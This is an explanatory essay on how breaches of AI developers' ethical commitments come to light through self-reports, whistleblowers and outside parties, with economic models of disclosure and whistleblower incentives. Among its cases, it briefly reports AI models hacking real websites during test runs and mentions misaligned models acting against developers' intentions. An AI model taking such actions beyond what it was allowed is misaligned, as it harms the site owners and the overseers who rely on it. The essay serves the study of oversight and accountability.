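# How Ethical Breaches in AI Development and Research Are Reported: Self-Reports, Whistleblowers and Outside Parties

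## Three routes by which a breach becomes known

Companies that develop artificial intelligence, and the researchers who study it, work under a growing body of rules. Some are laws, some are rules of research ethics, such as the duty to get consent from the people a study involves, and many others are promises that companies write for themselves. For example, under its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, Anthropic must strengthen its safeguards once a model reaches certain dangerous capabilities. Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, keeps a public log of this policy. An **ethical commitment** is any such standard that a developer or researcher has accepted or must follow, and a **breach** is conduct that breaks one.

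Only some statements of good intentions count as commitments. The third version of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, included safety goals that the company described as "no hard commitments", according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Missing one of those goals would not be a breach, but failing to publish a risk report every three to six months would be, because Anthropic committed to doing so. Google once pledged not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms, but removed the pledge in February 2025, as Fortune (2026) reported. The same work could therefore be a breach in 2024 and not in 2026. A breach can also be legal. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives the example of a company that releases a model without following its own safety policy, which may violate no existing law.

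A **self-report** is a disclosure by the organisation or researcher responsible for the breach. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its scaling policy and listed four shortfalls. It had finished one round of tests three days late. It had changed the tasks in a test of model autonomy without updating the policy, which an ambiguous clause could be read to require. It had run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and in one domain it had not designed its tests to establish the safety margin the policy called for. Anthropic judged the risk minimal in every case.

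An **insider report**, commonly called whistleblowing, comes from someone inside the organisation and may go to a manager, the board, a regulator or the public. The Washington Post's *Google helped Israeli military contractor with AI, whistleblower alleges* (2026) made one such report public. A former Google employee alleged that in 2024 the company broke its own AI policies by helping the contractor analyse drone footage. The Jerusalem Post reported that the complaint went to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator. Google denies the allegations, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Google Faces Ethics Controversy Over Gemini Support for Israeli Defense Contractor*.

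A **third-party report** comes from an outside party, such as an evaluator, watchdog, journalist, victim or research subject. In April 2026, after an outside tip, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work. One of these models was Mythos Preview, among the company's most capable. The access path had been open for several weeks, and Anthropic contained it within 90 minutes of learning about it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

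Real cases can involve more than one route. The Google complaint started with an insider and reached the public through journalists. The tip about the contractors came from outside, but Anthropic itself then described the episode in its August 2026 risk report. Anyone who counts cases by route has to decide which step to count. Contractors are also hard to classify because they see company systems daily but aren't employees, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* treats their claim to whistleblower protection as an open question.

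### Why outsiders see so little

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al.) had already observed in April 2020 that ethics principles were widespread in the industry, but that people outside a company often could not check its conduct against them. It proposed that developers make "verifiable claims", meaning falsifiable statements that others can bring evidence for or against. "We take safety seriously" is not such a claim, but "We will test every model at three-month intervals" is, provided somebody outside can find out when the tests took place. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield et al., 2021) noted that much of what the public knew about harms from AI came from academics and investigative journalists with limited access to the systems. Companies' commitments have since become far more specific, but the companies still hold most of the evidence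 needed to check them.

One reason is that companies use models they never release. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that a model used only by employees generates none of the user reports, academic studies, press coverage or competitor scrutiny that a public product does. Regulators then learn what the developer chooses to tell them. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where US government inspectors work on site with live access to monitoring data. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report disclosed an internal model, "Model 2", that was somewhat more capable than the company's released models and had not gone through the full set of pre-release tests. More such models may follow. In the interviews behind *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the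 question expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and only 20% expected a public release. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) treats disclosure about internal use as a likely precondition for any effective outside policy.

Test results are private too. According to Kwon and Casper's January 2026 reading of the California and New York laws on frontier AI, developers give regulators confidential summaries of risk but keep the underlying evaluation data, and neither law provides for independent verification. Outsiders can still examine the published argument. The evaluation nonprofit METR concluded in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey it cited was weak evidence. Such criticism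 can expose poor reasoning, but a reviewer would need the test data to discover that a company had misreported a test.

The people who do have the data have often signed agreements not to talk. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to promise never to disparage the company (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Some of this secrecy may now ease because a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). How much the auditors can reveal will depend on their access and their right to publish.

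### From observation to action

A breach leads to action only if someone observes the conduct, recognises it as a breach and reports it, someone else believes the report, and someone with power acts on it. The chance of this is the product of the chances of the five steps, where each is the chance that the step succeeds given that the earlier ones did. If every step has an 80% chance, the product is about 33%. Making one step certain raises it only to 41%, and if any step has a chance near zero, the whole route does too.

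Insiders are better placed than outsiders to observe a breach. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) found that at least 90% of a sample of 30 well-known whistleblowers from many industries worked for the organisation at fault. But insiders may not look for breaches, and an organisation cannot report one it has not found. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which its models had hacked real websites. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) stressed in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company had noticed none of them until events at OpenAI prompted the review. Members of Congress later complained, in a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, that Anthropic had not fully answered whether those three incidents were the only ones, or whether anybody had warned it beforehand.

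Recognising a breach takes knowledge of both the conduct and the rule. Outsiders seldom see the conduct, and employees who do see it may never have studied the published rule. Ambiguous wording makes breaches harder for everyone to recognise, as two of Anthropic's four admissions from 2024 illustrate. Revisions to the rule add to the difficulty. In May 2026 Anthropic changed its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons from AI that could "significantly help" an attacker to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to The Next Web, the company accepts that its models may give attackers significant help but holds that they do not meet the new threshold. An employee with a concern would need to know which version applied when the conduct occurred. Anthropic has at least given staff an informal way to ask whether something might violate the policy.

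The obstacle to reporting a breach is the harm it can bring to whoever reports it. A developer that discloses its own failures damages its reputation while its competitors stay quiet, which Avin and colleagues describe as a classic collective action problem. Whether it speaks up also depends on the detection probability, the chance that the breach becomes known if those responsible stay silent. Individuals risk retaliation, meaning harm done to a person for reporting, which between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample suffered. Outsiders are less exposed to harm from the company, but they usually have less to report.

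How readily people believe a report depends on who makes it. They tend to believe a company that admits a failure, because the admission hurts it, but they doubt that it has admitted everything. Mowshowitz welcomed Anthropic's August report on the presumption that the company was "not silently omitting the worst of it". That reservation has some basis, since Anthropic fully redacted an incident that a Claude model, reviewing the draft at the company's request, ranked among the most informative about the models' alignment. An insider may make a detailed allegation and still be doubted, because the employer holds the documents and can offer another account of the dispute and, if the insider leaves, of the departure. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) connects this problem with OpenAI's dismissals.

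Even a report that everyone believes may reach nobody willing to act. Half of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample made their first report to someone inside the organisation, but more than 80% made their last report to an outside party. That pattern fits people who tried the internal channel and gave up on it. An organisation that reports itself also decides what follows. After missing its three-month testing interval by three days, Anthropic lengthened the interval to six months. It argued that rushing makes tests worse, which may well be right, but no outsider had a say in the decision. People who expect no action also see little point in reporting, and Beri and Baker found that such distrust was a common deterrent.

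### The double role of managers

A manager can observe a breach and report it like any other employee, often from a better position. Roughly 80% of the insiders in Beri and Baker's sample were mid-level employees or executives. But subordinates are also likely to report to their manager first, who must then decide whether to believe the report, whether it describes a breach, and whether to take it to someone with more authority. Several of the five steps can thus depend on one person, who may have approved the conduct or be answerable for the deadline it helped to meet. People involved in a breach can still report it honestly, and between 20% and 33% of the whistleblowers in the sample were themselves complicit. However, a manager who passes a report upwards takes on some of the subordinate's risk, and usually faces no consequences for setting it aside. If the report is set aside, senior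 leaders may never hear of the breach, in which case the organisation cannot self-report it.

At the top of a company the two roles merge, because the executives who could report a failure also decide what the company discloses. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions. The decision was "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. The disagreement became public only because Anthropic published the Claude model's review of its draft. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* describes channels that lead directly to a board or a government office. Employees can use these to go around a manager who refuses to act.

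### Breach, incident and warning

An incident is a harmful or dangerous event, and it can happen even when everyone follows the rules. It may also be a sign of something worse, as with the 2026 hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which Mowshowitz traces to a series of failures at OpenAI. A warning concerns harm that may come later. When 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter in June 2024 asking for a "right to warn", ordinary whistleblower law was of little use to them because, as Sayidali and colleagues explain, the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

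Some cases are hard to assign to a single route. Anthropic runs classifiers, separate programs that block answers which could help someone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, these classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors test and rate its models. A flag intended only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so no reviewer saw the traffic. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated some 133 million exchanges. When Anthropic found the gap, it had a Claude model screen everything the users had written. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

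Nothing in The Next Web's account suggests that anyone chose to leave the classifiers off. This was still a breach if Anthropic had committed to keeping them running wherever a model needed them. If it had committed only to reasonable care, this could pass as an incident without fault, although eleven months is a long time for nobody to check. A company describing its own failure has good reason to call it an incident, because people then ask what needs repair rather than who is responsible. Anthropic also wrote that the discovery made "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely.

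### The breaches nobody reports

Different kinds of evidence show different parts of how breaches become known. Economic models show when reporting is worthwhile, given assumptions about penalties and detection, but not how often people report. In experiments, researchers stage the breach, so they can count the people who stay silent, but participants risk far less than their careers. Surveys can reach people who saw a breach and told no one, if they answer honestly. Records from other industries show who uncovered the wrongdoing that came to light. Laws and company policies show what protection exists on paper. Recent AI cases show in detail what happened to a few reports, mostly ones that attracted publicity.

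Most of this evidence is biased because it leaves out unreported breaches. Beri and Baker wanted to compare successful reports with failed ones and with unreported wrongdoing, but cases of the last two kinds rarely become public. They also suspect that fame distorted their sample, in which only 13% of whistleblowers were anonymous, perhaps because a named person makes a better news story. Suppose that 100 breaches occur and 20 come to light, 12 of them through insiders. Insiders will account for 60% of the recorded discoveries, though they exposed only 12% of the breaches, and the record will not show who saw the other 80. If the number of reports doubles the following year, breaches may have doubled, or people may have become twice as likely to report them. Comparisons between companies are ambiguous in the same way. According to The Next Web, no rival has published anything comparable to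 Anthropic's account of its failed safeguards. The rivals may have had no such failures, never looked for them, or found them and kept quiet.

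## When an organisation gains by reporting itself: economic models

An organisation that discovers its own breach can report it or stay silent. Economists model the choice as a comparison of expected costs. This comparison explains why companies keep quiet about breaches they know of and why they may prefer not to look for others.

### How leniency works

**Leniency** is a lower penalty for an organisation that reports itself. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) showed how it can save money without weakening deterrence. In the simplest version of the model, an authority inspects everyone with probability p and fines offenders an amount F. Offending therefore costs pF on average, and people offend only if they gain more than that. If offenders can instead confess and pay a smaller penalty, L, they will do so when L is less than pF. When the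 authority sets L just below pF, every offender confesses. Offending costs almost exactly what it did before, so the same people offend, but the authority saves the cost of inspecting those who confessed.

Suppose 1,000 companies must follow a rule and 100 break it. A regulator inspects one company in ten and fines offenders $1 million, so an offender that stays silent pays $100,000 on average. If offenders that report themselves pay $99,000, all 100 should come forward. The regulator must still inspect a tenth of the other 900 companies, because nobody would confess without the threat of inspection, but it now makes 90 inspections instead of 100. The saving is greater when the authority already knows about the harm and only needs to find who caused it, since a confession then ends the search. There may be no saving where officers simply watch for violations, as on a road. Kaplow and Shavell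 also mention, in a footnote, that an early report of a toxic spill makes it easier to limit the damage. With dangerous AI systems, that benefit could be far greater than the saving on inspections.

The discount has to be large when detection is unlikely. If the probability of detection is 10%, the authority must waive more than 90% of the fine, and if it is 50%, more than half. Kaplow and Shavell thought that real discounts were often too small, although firms did frequently report environmental and safety violations. They also suggested that some offenders underestimate the risk, some do not realise they have broken a rule, and some know the authority is unlikely to catch them in particular. An AI company whose breach left evidence only on its own servers belongs to the last group, so a discount that suits the average offender will not persuade it to report.

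### Adding publicity

The fine may be the smaller part of what a company stands to lose. Let r be the reputational loss from reporting a breach, and R the loss if the company stays silent and someone exposes it. The company gains by reporting when

L + r < p(F + R)

A hypothetical company has a 10% chance of being caught, which would bring a $1 million fine and a $20 million reputational loss. Staying silent therefore costs it $2.1 million on average (0.1 × $21 million). If the regulator waives the fine for companies that report themselves, a public report that does as much reputational damage as being caught still costs $20 million, so it saves money only if the chance of being caught exceeds about 95%. A confidential report that does $1 million of reputational damage saves money even when that chance is 10%.

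| Type of report | L | r | Cost of reporting | Reporting pays if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public, fine waived | $0 | $20 million | $20 million | 95% |
| Public, fine waived, half the damage because the company was candid | $0 | $10 million | $10 million | 48% |
| Confidential, fine waived | $0 | $1 million | $1 million | 5% |
| Confidential, full fine | $1 million | $1 million | $2 million | 10% |

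Leniency hardly affects the decision to report publicly, because the regulator can waive only $1 million and the company fears losing another $20 million. A higher fine for staying silent would help, but if the chance of detection is 10%, the fine would have to exceed $180 million.

A confidential channel can make reporting too cheap. If the regulator waives the fine, a breach costs the company $1 million instead of $2.1 million, so the company has less reason to avoid breaches. If the regulator charges the full fine, a breach costs $2 million, which is just low enough that the company still reports it. In this example, the regulator doesn't need to offer leniency when reports are confidential.

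That result depends on the breach staying secret. A journalist or a former employee may still expose a breach that the regulator already knows about. If the chance of this remains 10%, the expected reputational loss after a confidential report is $2 million rather than $1 million. Reporting then saves the company only the expected fine of $100,000, so the company gains only if the regulator waives more than 90% of the fine. The public might be more forgiving of a company that had already told the regulator.

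*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) made an early proposal for changing these costs. Developers would describe their training runs and products only to governments, but would also share information about risks, incidents, near misses and safeguards with outside experts and other developers. Reports to experts and competitors could omit the developer's name, which should reduce r. However, the details of an evaluation may still identify the developer, which is a real weakness when there are so few frontier companies. Safe harbours would reduce L by protecting companies from legal liability for taking part, and sanctions for misreporting would raise F.

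Under the proposal, only developers that contribute reports would receive reports from others, a benefit that the inequality leaves out. Kolt and colleagues also suggested that developers pay a deposit and get it back as they take part in good faith. However, a developer that conceals a breach looks the same as one that has none, so the less likely detection is, the less the threat of losing the deposit would deter concealment.

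Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) also suggested legal safe harbours, because without them companies may have strong reasons to suppress information about risk. It is harder to decide how much protection to offer, because a complete safe harbour combined with a confidential channel could weaken deterrence more than is needed to obtain the report, as in the example above.

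### The incentive not to look

The inequality applies to a company that already knows about its breach. Often the company would have to search first, and searching can increase its liability. Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, proved this for companies that are liable for employees' crimes regardless of how hard they tried to prevent them. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, gave an example. Without monitoring, five employees commit an offence and the government detects each offence with a probability of one in five, so the company expects to pay one fine. With monitoring, only three employees offend, but the probability of detection rises to one in two, partly because the government can demand the company's records. The company would then expect to pay one and a half fines plus the cost of monitoring, so it will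 not monitor. Raising the fine makes monitoring even less attractive.

Arlen and Kraakman propose reducing the fine if the company monitors and reports. If monitoring costs a tenth of a fine, the company in the example will monitor if doing so cuts its fine by more than 40%. Cancelling the fine would also work, but the company would then not pay for the harm its business causes, and would do too much of that business. They therefore keep a substantial penalty even for companies that meet every duty. The discount also requires a court to judge whether the monitoring was good enough, which is difficult when there is no standard method, as with many tests of frontier AI.

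AI companies hold vast records of the kind that Arlen and Kraakman had in mind. Anthropic's review of its test runs, for example, produced evidence of three intrusions that the company had missed. A company that cared only about its liability would not have reviewed the logs. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI, cites evidence from cyber insurance that fear of liability leads some companies to bury forensic findings after cyberattacks, to avoid creating proof of negligence.

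*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) showed that a duty to disclose can also discourage testing. In a rough version of the argument, half of all products are dangerous. A company earns $9 million if buyers know that its product is safe, nothing if they know it is dangerous, and $4.5 million if they think the odds are even. If the law requires companies to disclose every test result, a test leads to either $9 million or nothing. The average is $4.5 million, which the company could have earned without testing, so it has no reason to pay for a test.

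If disclosure is instead voluntary and half of all companies test, then of every four companies, one finds its product safe and publishes the result, one finds its product dangerous and keeps quiet, and two never test. Buyers cannot tell the three silent companies apart, but they know that two of the three products are dangerous, so each silent company earns $3 million. A company that tests has an even chance of earning $9 million or $3 million, for an average of $6 million. That is $3 million more than it would earn without testing, so it would pay up to $3 million for a test. In Polinsky and Shavell's full model, a test also has some value under mandatory disclosure, but always less than under voluntary disclosure.

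They conclude that either rule can be better for society. Voluntary disclosure leads to more testing but reveals only good results, while mandatory disclosure also reveals bad ones. The extra testing helps little when the aim is to learn about breaches, because outsiders need the bad results. However, a company that tests in private may quietly fix what it finds, a possibility their model leaves out.

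The best rule may also depend on what the company already knows. *Optimal Disclosure Mandate in Supply Chains* (Wong, Yang and Zhukov, 2024) studies firms that can investigate the social and environmental conduct of their suppliers. If a firm does not know how a supplier behaves, the market learns most when the firm can investigate in secret and choose what to disclose. If the firm does know, open investigation and mandatory disclosure work better. Applied to AI companies, this would favour a strict duty to report known breaches and gentler treatment of breaches the company finds by searching.

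It is unclear how large these effects are in practice. In *Negative Product Disclosure and Innovation*, Kao and Cunningham (2026) found that innovation in some medical devices fell by 17% after the US regulator released 6 million withheld reports of harm. They attribute the fall mainly to what firms learned about their competitors' products, rather than to losing the ability to withhold information about their own.

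The incentive not to look for problems matters most when a reporting duty depends on the company's own investigation. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, consider a rule that requires a company to report only in the context of a risk assessment. If the law sets no minimum standard for the assessment, the company gains by doing a weak one or none. Kolt and colleagues warned in 2024 that a duty to disclose safety tests could deter rigorous testing.

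Arnold and Llerena's remedy is to set minimum requirements for testing. Polinsky and Shavell's reasoning supports this, because mandatory disclosure would not reduce testing if a government could control it perfectly. But regulators know too little to do that. US rules, for example, require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. An AI rule could fail similarly if it required a test without saying how hard testers must try to draw out a model's full ability, an area where Anthropic itself fell short in 2024. Arnold and Llerena would also let companies anonymise and aggregate their reports, so that looking for problems is less risky for them.

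### Silence as bad news

Companies might disclose their safety records without being required to if people assumed the worst of those that stay silent. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument, which economists call "unraveling". Imagine ten companies whose safety records range from 1, the worst, to 10. If all are silent, customers assume an average record of 5.5, so the companies with records of 6 to 10 gain by revealing them. Customers then know that the silent companies average 3, so those with records of 4 and 5 disclose too. The company with a 3 follows, and then the one with a 2. Only the worst company is still silent, and customers can infer its record from its silence.

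The argument assumes that every company knows its own record. AI companies often do not; Anthropic's classifier failure, for example, went unnoticed for a long time. When some companies don't know their records, a company that knows its own is bad can stay silent and be mistaken for one of them. In the example with the $9 million product, a company with a bad test result earned $3 million instead of nothing because buyers could not distinguish it from those that had never tested. Polinsky and Shavell show that companies can stay silent indefinitely for this reason.

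Companies must also be able to prove what they disclose. An AI developer can publish a good test result, but it can hardly prove that it has had no other failures, especially when outsiders cannot see its data. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), a paper on how little buyers know about the quality of AI systems, notes that developers can be selective about the benchmark scores and "model cards" (summary documents) they voluntarily release. Similarly, when nutrition labels were voluntary, makers of healthier foods tended to use them, while makers of less healthy ones often did not.

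Finally, the audience has to notice a company's silence and punish it. Customers may not care about a breach that endangers only other people, and nobody suspects a company of hiding a kind of failure they have never heard of. When Anthropic published an account of its failed classifiers, The Next Web's headline was about Anthropic, although the unraveling argument implies that readers should have become suspicious of rivals that had published nothing comparable.

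Outsiders can infer more from a company's silence when they know a report is due. They would notice, for example, if Anthropic skipped one of its regular risk reports. This is a further advantage of periodic reports, which Arnold and Llerena favour mainly because they spare companies a rushed assessment before each release. Silence would be even easier to interpret if each report had to state whether the company had found any breaches. A company with something to hide would then have to lie, which is riskier than saying nothing.

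### Models of disclosure by AI developers

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) adds competitors by modelling a laboratory that has found proof of a dangerous capability in its own system. Publishing a warning lets defenders protect themselves, for example by patching software. But dangerous capabilities are more common in advanced systems, so a rival may conclude from the warning that the laboratory is ahead and speed up its own research. The resulting competitive loss is part of the cost of reporting in the inequality. It is greatest for laboratories with a valuable lead, so they withhold warnings more often.

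Rewarding laboratories for publishing warnings can therefore raise the risk of an accident. In Ding's numerical illustration, a moderate reward leads 18% of advanced laboratories and 28% of the others to publish a warning when they have found a danger, and the rival speeds up after 61% of warnings. A larger reward raises the reporting rates to 33% and 50%, but the rival then speeds up after every warning, and on balance the warnings make an accident more likely. If Ding adds a confidential channel alongside public warnings at the moderate reward, the rival speeds up after only 8% of public warnings. The reduction in accident risk grows from 0.02 to 0.16 percentage points, even though confidential reports help defenders less.

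In this model, public warnings always reduce accident risk when the laboratory gets no outside reward for them. A laboratory whose only motive is to prevent an accident would not go to the trouble of issuing a warning that made one more likely. This result is less certain if the laboratory expects good publicity or legal protection from the warning, or if the danger falls mainly on people whose losses it does not share.

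The evidence that rivals respond in this way is only suggestive. Ding notes that OpenAI began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. But it is unclear from public records whether Anthropic's warning in April 2026 about the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview changed OpenAI's plans. A warning about a dangerous capability also differs from an admission of a breach, which may reveal carelessness but no progress. Some disclosures reveal both carelessness and progress. When Anthropic admitted that its testing of its internal Model 2 was incomplete, it also revealed to competitors that it had something better than its released models.

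In the older theory the probability of detection is fixed, but in *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) it depends on how commentators and regulators behave. When commentators investigate developers accurately, developers find it harder to ignore safety, but regulators then invest less in their own checks. If commentators gain too little from accurate reporting, it collapses and unsafe development increases. A regulator that relies on the press could therefore leave developers unchecked.

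*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), a simulation of the market for AI evaluations, models reputational damage in more detail. An incident damages a company's reputation more if its market share is large, and the incident's weight halves in about two rounds. If real reputations recover that quickly, R is smaller than it looks on the day of a scandal, and companies have more reason to stay silent. The simulation leaves out whistleblowers and regulators who discover hidden failures during an audit, so it cannot show how a company's choice would change if it expected an employee to report it.

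## When employees, managers and outsiders report: economic models

An employee who sees a breach usually has no fine to avoid by reporting it. The employee has to weigh the harm that a report could stop against the harm it could bring to whoever makes it. Let a be the chance that someone acts on the report, and V the value the employee places on stopping the harm. Let A be the award for reporting, if there is one, and w the chance of receiving it. Let t be the chance of retaliation and C its cost. The employee gains by reporting when

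aV + wA > tC

Suppose an employee who reports a breach has a 50% chance of losing $2 million in equity, roughly what Daniel Kokotajlo risked at OpenAI. The expected loss is $1 million. Under US securities law, the SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects, but only when sanctions exceed $1 million. A fine just over $1 million would therefore yield at most about $300,000. To cover the employee's expected loss, the fine would have to exceed $3.3 million at the 30% rate or $10 million at the 10% rate. If the report had only a 50% chance of success, those amounts would double.

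Without an award, the employee reports only out of concern about the harm. If a report has a 25% chance of leading to action, stopping the harm must be worth more than $4 million to the employee. Few people would give up $4 million over a safety test that ran three days late, but someone who expects a model to help kill thousands of people might. If better protection cuts the chance of retaliation from 50% to 10%, that threshold falls to $800,000.

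Current AI laws offer no financial awards for reporting. California's SB 53 protects some employees of frontier developers from retaliation but does not pay them. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, describes only two award programmes, those of the SEC and the Department of Justice. An AI employee could qualify for an award if the breach also broke another law, for instance by misleading investors. The Justice Department pays awards from forfeited proceeds, and only for certain kinds of crime. Criminal fines do not count towards its awards, according to JD Supra.

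### What rewards change

The best way to encourage reports depends on why people make them. Heyes and Kapur (2009), in *An economic model of whistle-blower policy*, compared three motives in a model without rewards: clearing one's conscience, serving the public good and punishing the employer. An employee with a troubled conscience may feel better after reporting even if nobody acts. One who wants to prevent harm gains only if the regulator responds, and one with a grudge gains more if the fine is large. Higher fines would therefore attract people with grudges, and might put off an employee who wants the breach to stop but doesn't want colleagues to lose their jobs. They found that the best policy does not generally involve imposing the highest possible penalties, or pursuing every complaint even when pursuit is free.

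People may also lie to get rewards. Givati (2015), in *A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards*, models an employer who decides whether to break the law and an employee who may report it, truthfully or not. If a breach earns a company $2 million and the fine is $10 million, a 20% chance of a fine is enough to deter the breach. But if false reports also give a company that obeys the law a 10% chance of a fine, obeying costs it $1 million on average, and the chance of a fine for breaking the law has to rise to 30%. The authority must therefore offer a larger reward to bring in more true reports. When false reports succeed too easily, the necessary reward would attract so many of them that Givati recommends no reward at all.

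Rewards should also rise with what an employee stands to lose by reporting, but again only up to a point. *Of Snitches and Riches* (Givati, 2017) suggests that young employees at a start-up may need larger rewards than car workers close to retirement because they have more of a career to lose. Many AI employees resemble the start-up employees. If the personal loss is very high, though, the best policy in the model is to pay nothing and tolerate the breach. That may be sensible for petty fraud, but much less so when the breach could endanger large numbers of people.

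*Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud* concludes that severe retaliation calls for both larger rewards and tougher penalties for false reports, but that this combination fails where courts often make mistakes. This is a serious problem for AI because experts disagree about what many safety tests show. An honest employee who suspects that a test was inadequate, but can't prove it, may fear the penalty more than a liar does.

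Iwasaki (2018), in *Effects of External Whistleblower Rewards on Internal Reporting*, found that rewards for reporting to regulators lead employees to bypass internal channels only when the rewards are large. Companies often raise this risk as an objection to rewards. With no reward, a company can ignore an internal complaint because the employee is unlikely to go to a regulator. A moderate reward makes the threat of going to a regulator credible, so internal complaints become more effective and more employees make them. A very large reward reduces internal complaints because employees may gain more by waiting for the breach and reporting it to a regulator. Suppose an internal report would certainly stop a breach, and stopping it is worth $200,000 to the employee. The employee would still report internally if the regulator's reward after the breach were $100,000, but might let the breach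 happen if it were $1 million.

AI laws start with no reward, so in this model a modest one would increase internal reports. Real rewards may also be too small to crowd out internal reporting. A newer article by Iwasaki rejects the claim that reward laws discourage internal reporting, according to *International Criticism of Whistleblower Rewards Shown to be Unsubstantiated* (Leeb, 2025), which was published by an outlet that campaigns for whistleblower laws. A less familiar objection is that rewards can lead employers to avoid hiring people who seem likely to report, as *Whistle-blowing and the incentive to hire* (De Mot, 2024) shows. An AI company that screened applicants this way might turn away those who care most about safety.

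### Intimidation and the unpredictable regulator

So far the chance of retaliation has been fixed. In Chassang and Padró i Miquel's *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (2014), the manager who commits the breach chooses whether to threaten retaliation, and the regulator's policy affects how well the threat works. The regulator first announces how often it will investigate after an accusation, and how often after a report that all is well. The manager then decides whether to commit a breach and how severely to punish the employee if an investigation follows. The employee knows whether there was a breach and reports to the regulator. The manager doesn't see the report, only whether an investigation takes place.

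If a regulator investigates every accusation and nothing else, any investigation proves that the employee talked. The manager can therefore silence the employee by threatening severe retaliation, and never has to carry out the threat because no investigation follows. The regulator receives no accusations and can't tell whether the company is behaving honestly or its employees are afraid to report.

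The remedy is to sometimes investigate when nobody has complained. An investigation is then no longer proof that the employee complained, and the manager will sometimes have to carry out the threat against an employee who stayed silent. Retaliating also takes effort or risks further trouble for the manager.

In one numerical example, the manager gains 5 from a breach and loses 10 if an investigation finds it. The best policy is to investigate 50% of accusations and about 5% of clean reports. If the employee speaks freely, the manager's expected loss is 5, which cancels the gain. To silence the employee, the manager would have to threaten a punishment, and inflicting it would lose the manager about 87. There is still about a 5% chance of an investigation after a clean report, and the manager would then lose both the 87 and the 10, so the expected loss is again about 5. The manager gains nothing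 either way, so there is no breach.

Suppose 10 out of 100 employees accuse their managers. The regulator investigates about five of those managers and about five of the other 90. A manager under investigation who blames the employee will be wrong about half the time. The regulator could investigate all ten accusations and protect the accusers equally well, but it would also have to investigate about nine managers nobody had accused.

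Ignoring half of all accusations is hard to defend when one of them may concern a catastrophic danger. Frequent inspections could also hide that an employee had made an accusation, while letting the inspector follow it up during a routine visit. A leak would still expose the employee, and the inspector's questions might too if only two or three people knew the facts. Chassang and Padró i Miquel also warn that this concealment helps malicious employees make false accusations. If investigations harm honest managers, more random investigations also give managers less reason to stay honest.

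Their model also gives regulators a way to interpret silence. A regulator should first investigate more often without complaints, until employees feel safe enough to complain. It should then raise the rates of investigation with and without complaints in the same proportion. An investigation still reveals no more about who complained than it did before, so employees are just as willing to speak. If complaints then fall, the likely reason is that there are fewer breaches.

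### Managers who share the blame

Chassang and Padró i Miquel point out that employees may not complain about a manager to the manager's boss if they fear that the two will share information. Iwasaki avoids this problem by assuming that internal reports go to an incorruptible compliance department. In practice, many internal reports go to a manager who approved the conduct or failed to prevent it.

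Such a manager faces a smaller version of the company's choice about whether to report itself. Suppose that passing a report up would cost the manager $200,000 in lost bonuses and promotion. If the manager withholds it, there is a 10% chance that the breach will come out anyway and cost the manager a job worth $1 million. Withholding the report costs $100,000 on average, which is less than passing it up. If the employee can also go directly to the board, the chance of exposure might rise to 30%, and withholding the report would then cost $300,000 on average. The direct channel can therefore change what managers do even if employees rarely use it.

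Filtering by managers also makes employees less willing to report. If senior leaders would act on 40% of the complaints they heard, but managers passed on only half, an employee's complaint would have a 20% chance of leading to action. The risk of retaliation would be no lower, because the manager would still know who had complained. A manager can also soften a complaint, for example by describing a missed safety test as a scheduling question, which is harder to detect and easier to excuse than withholding the complaint.

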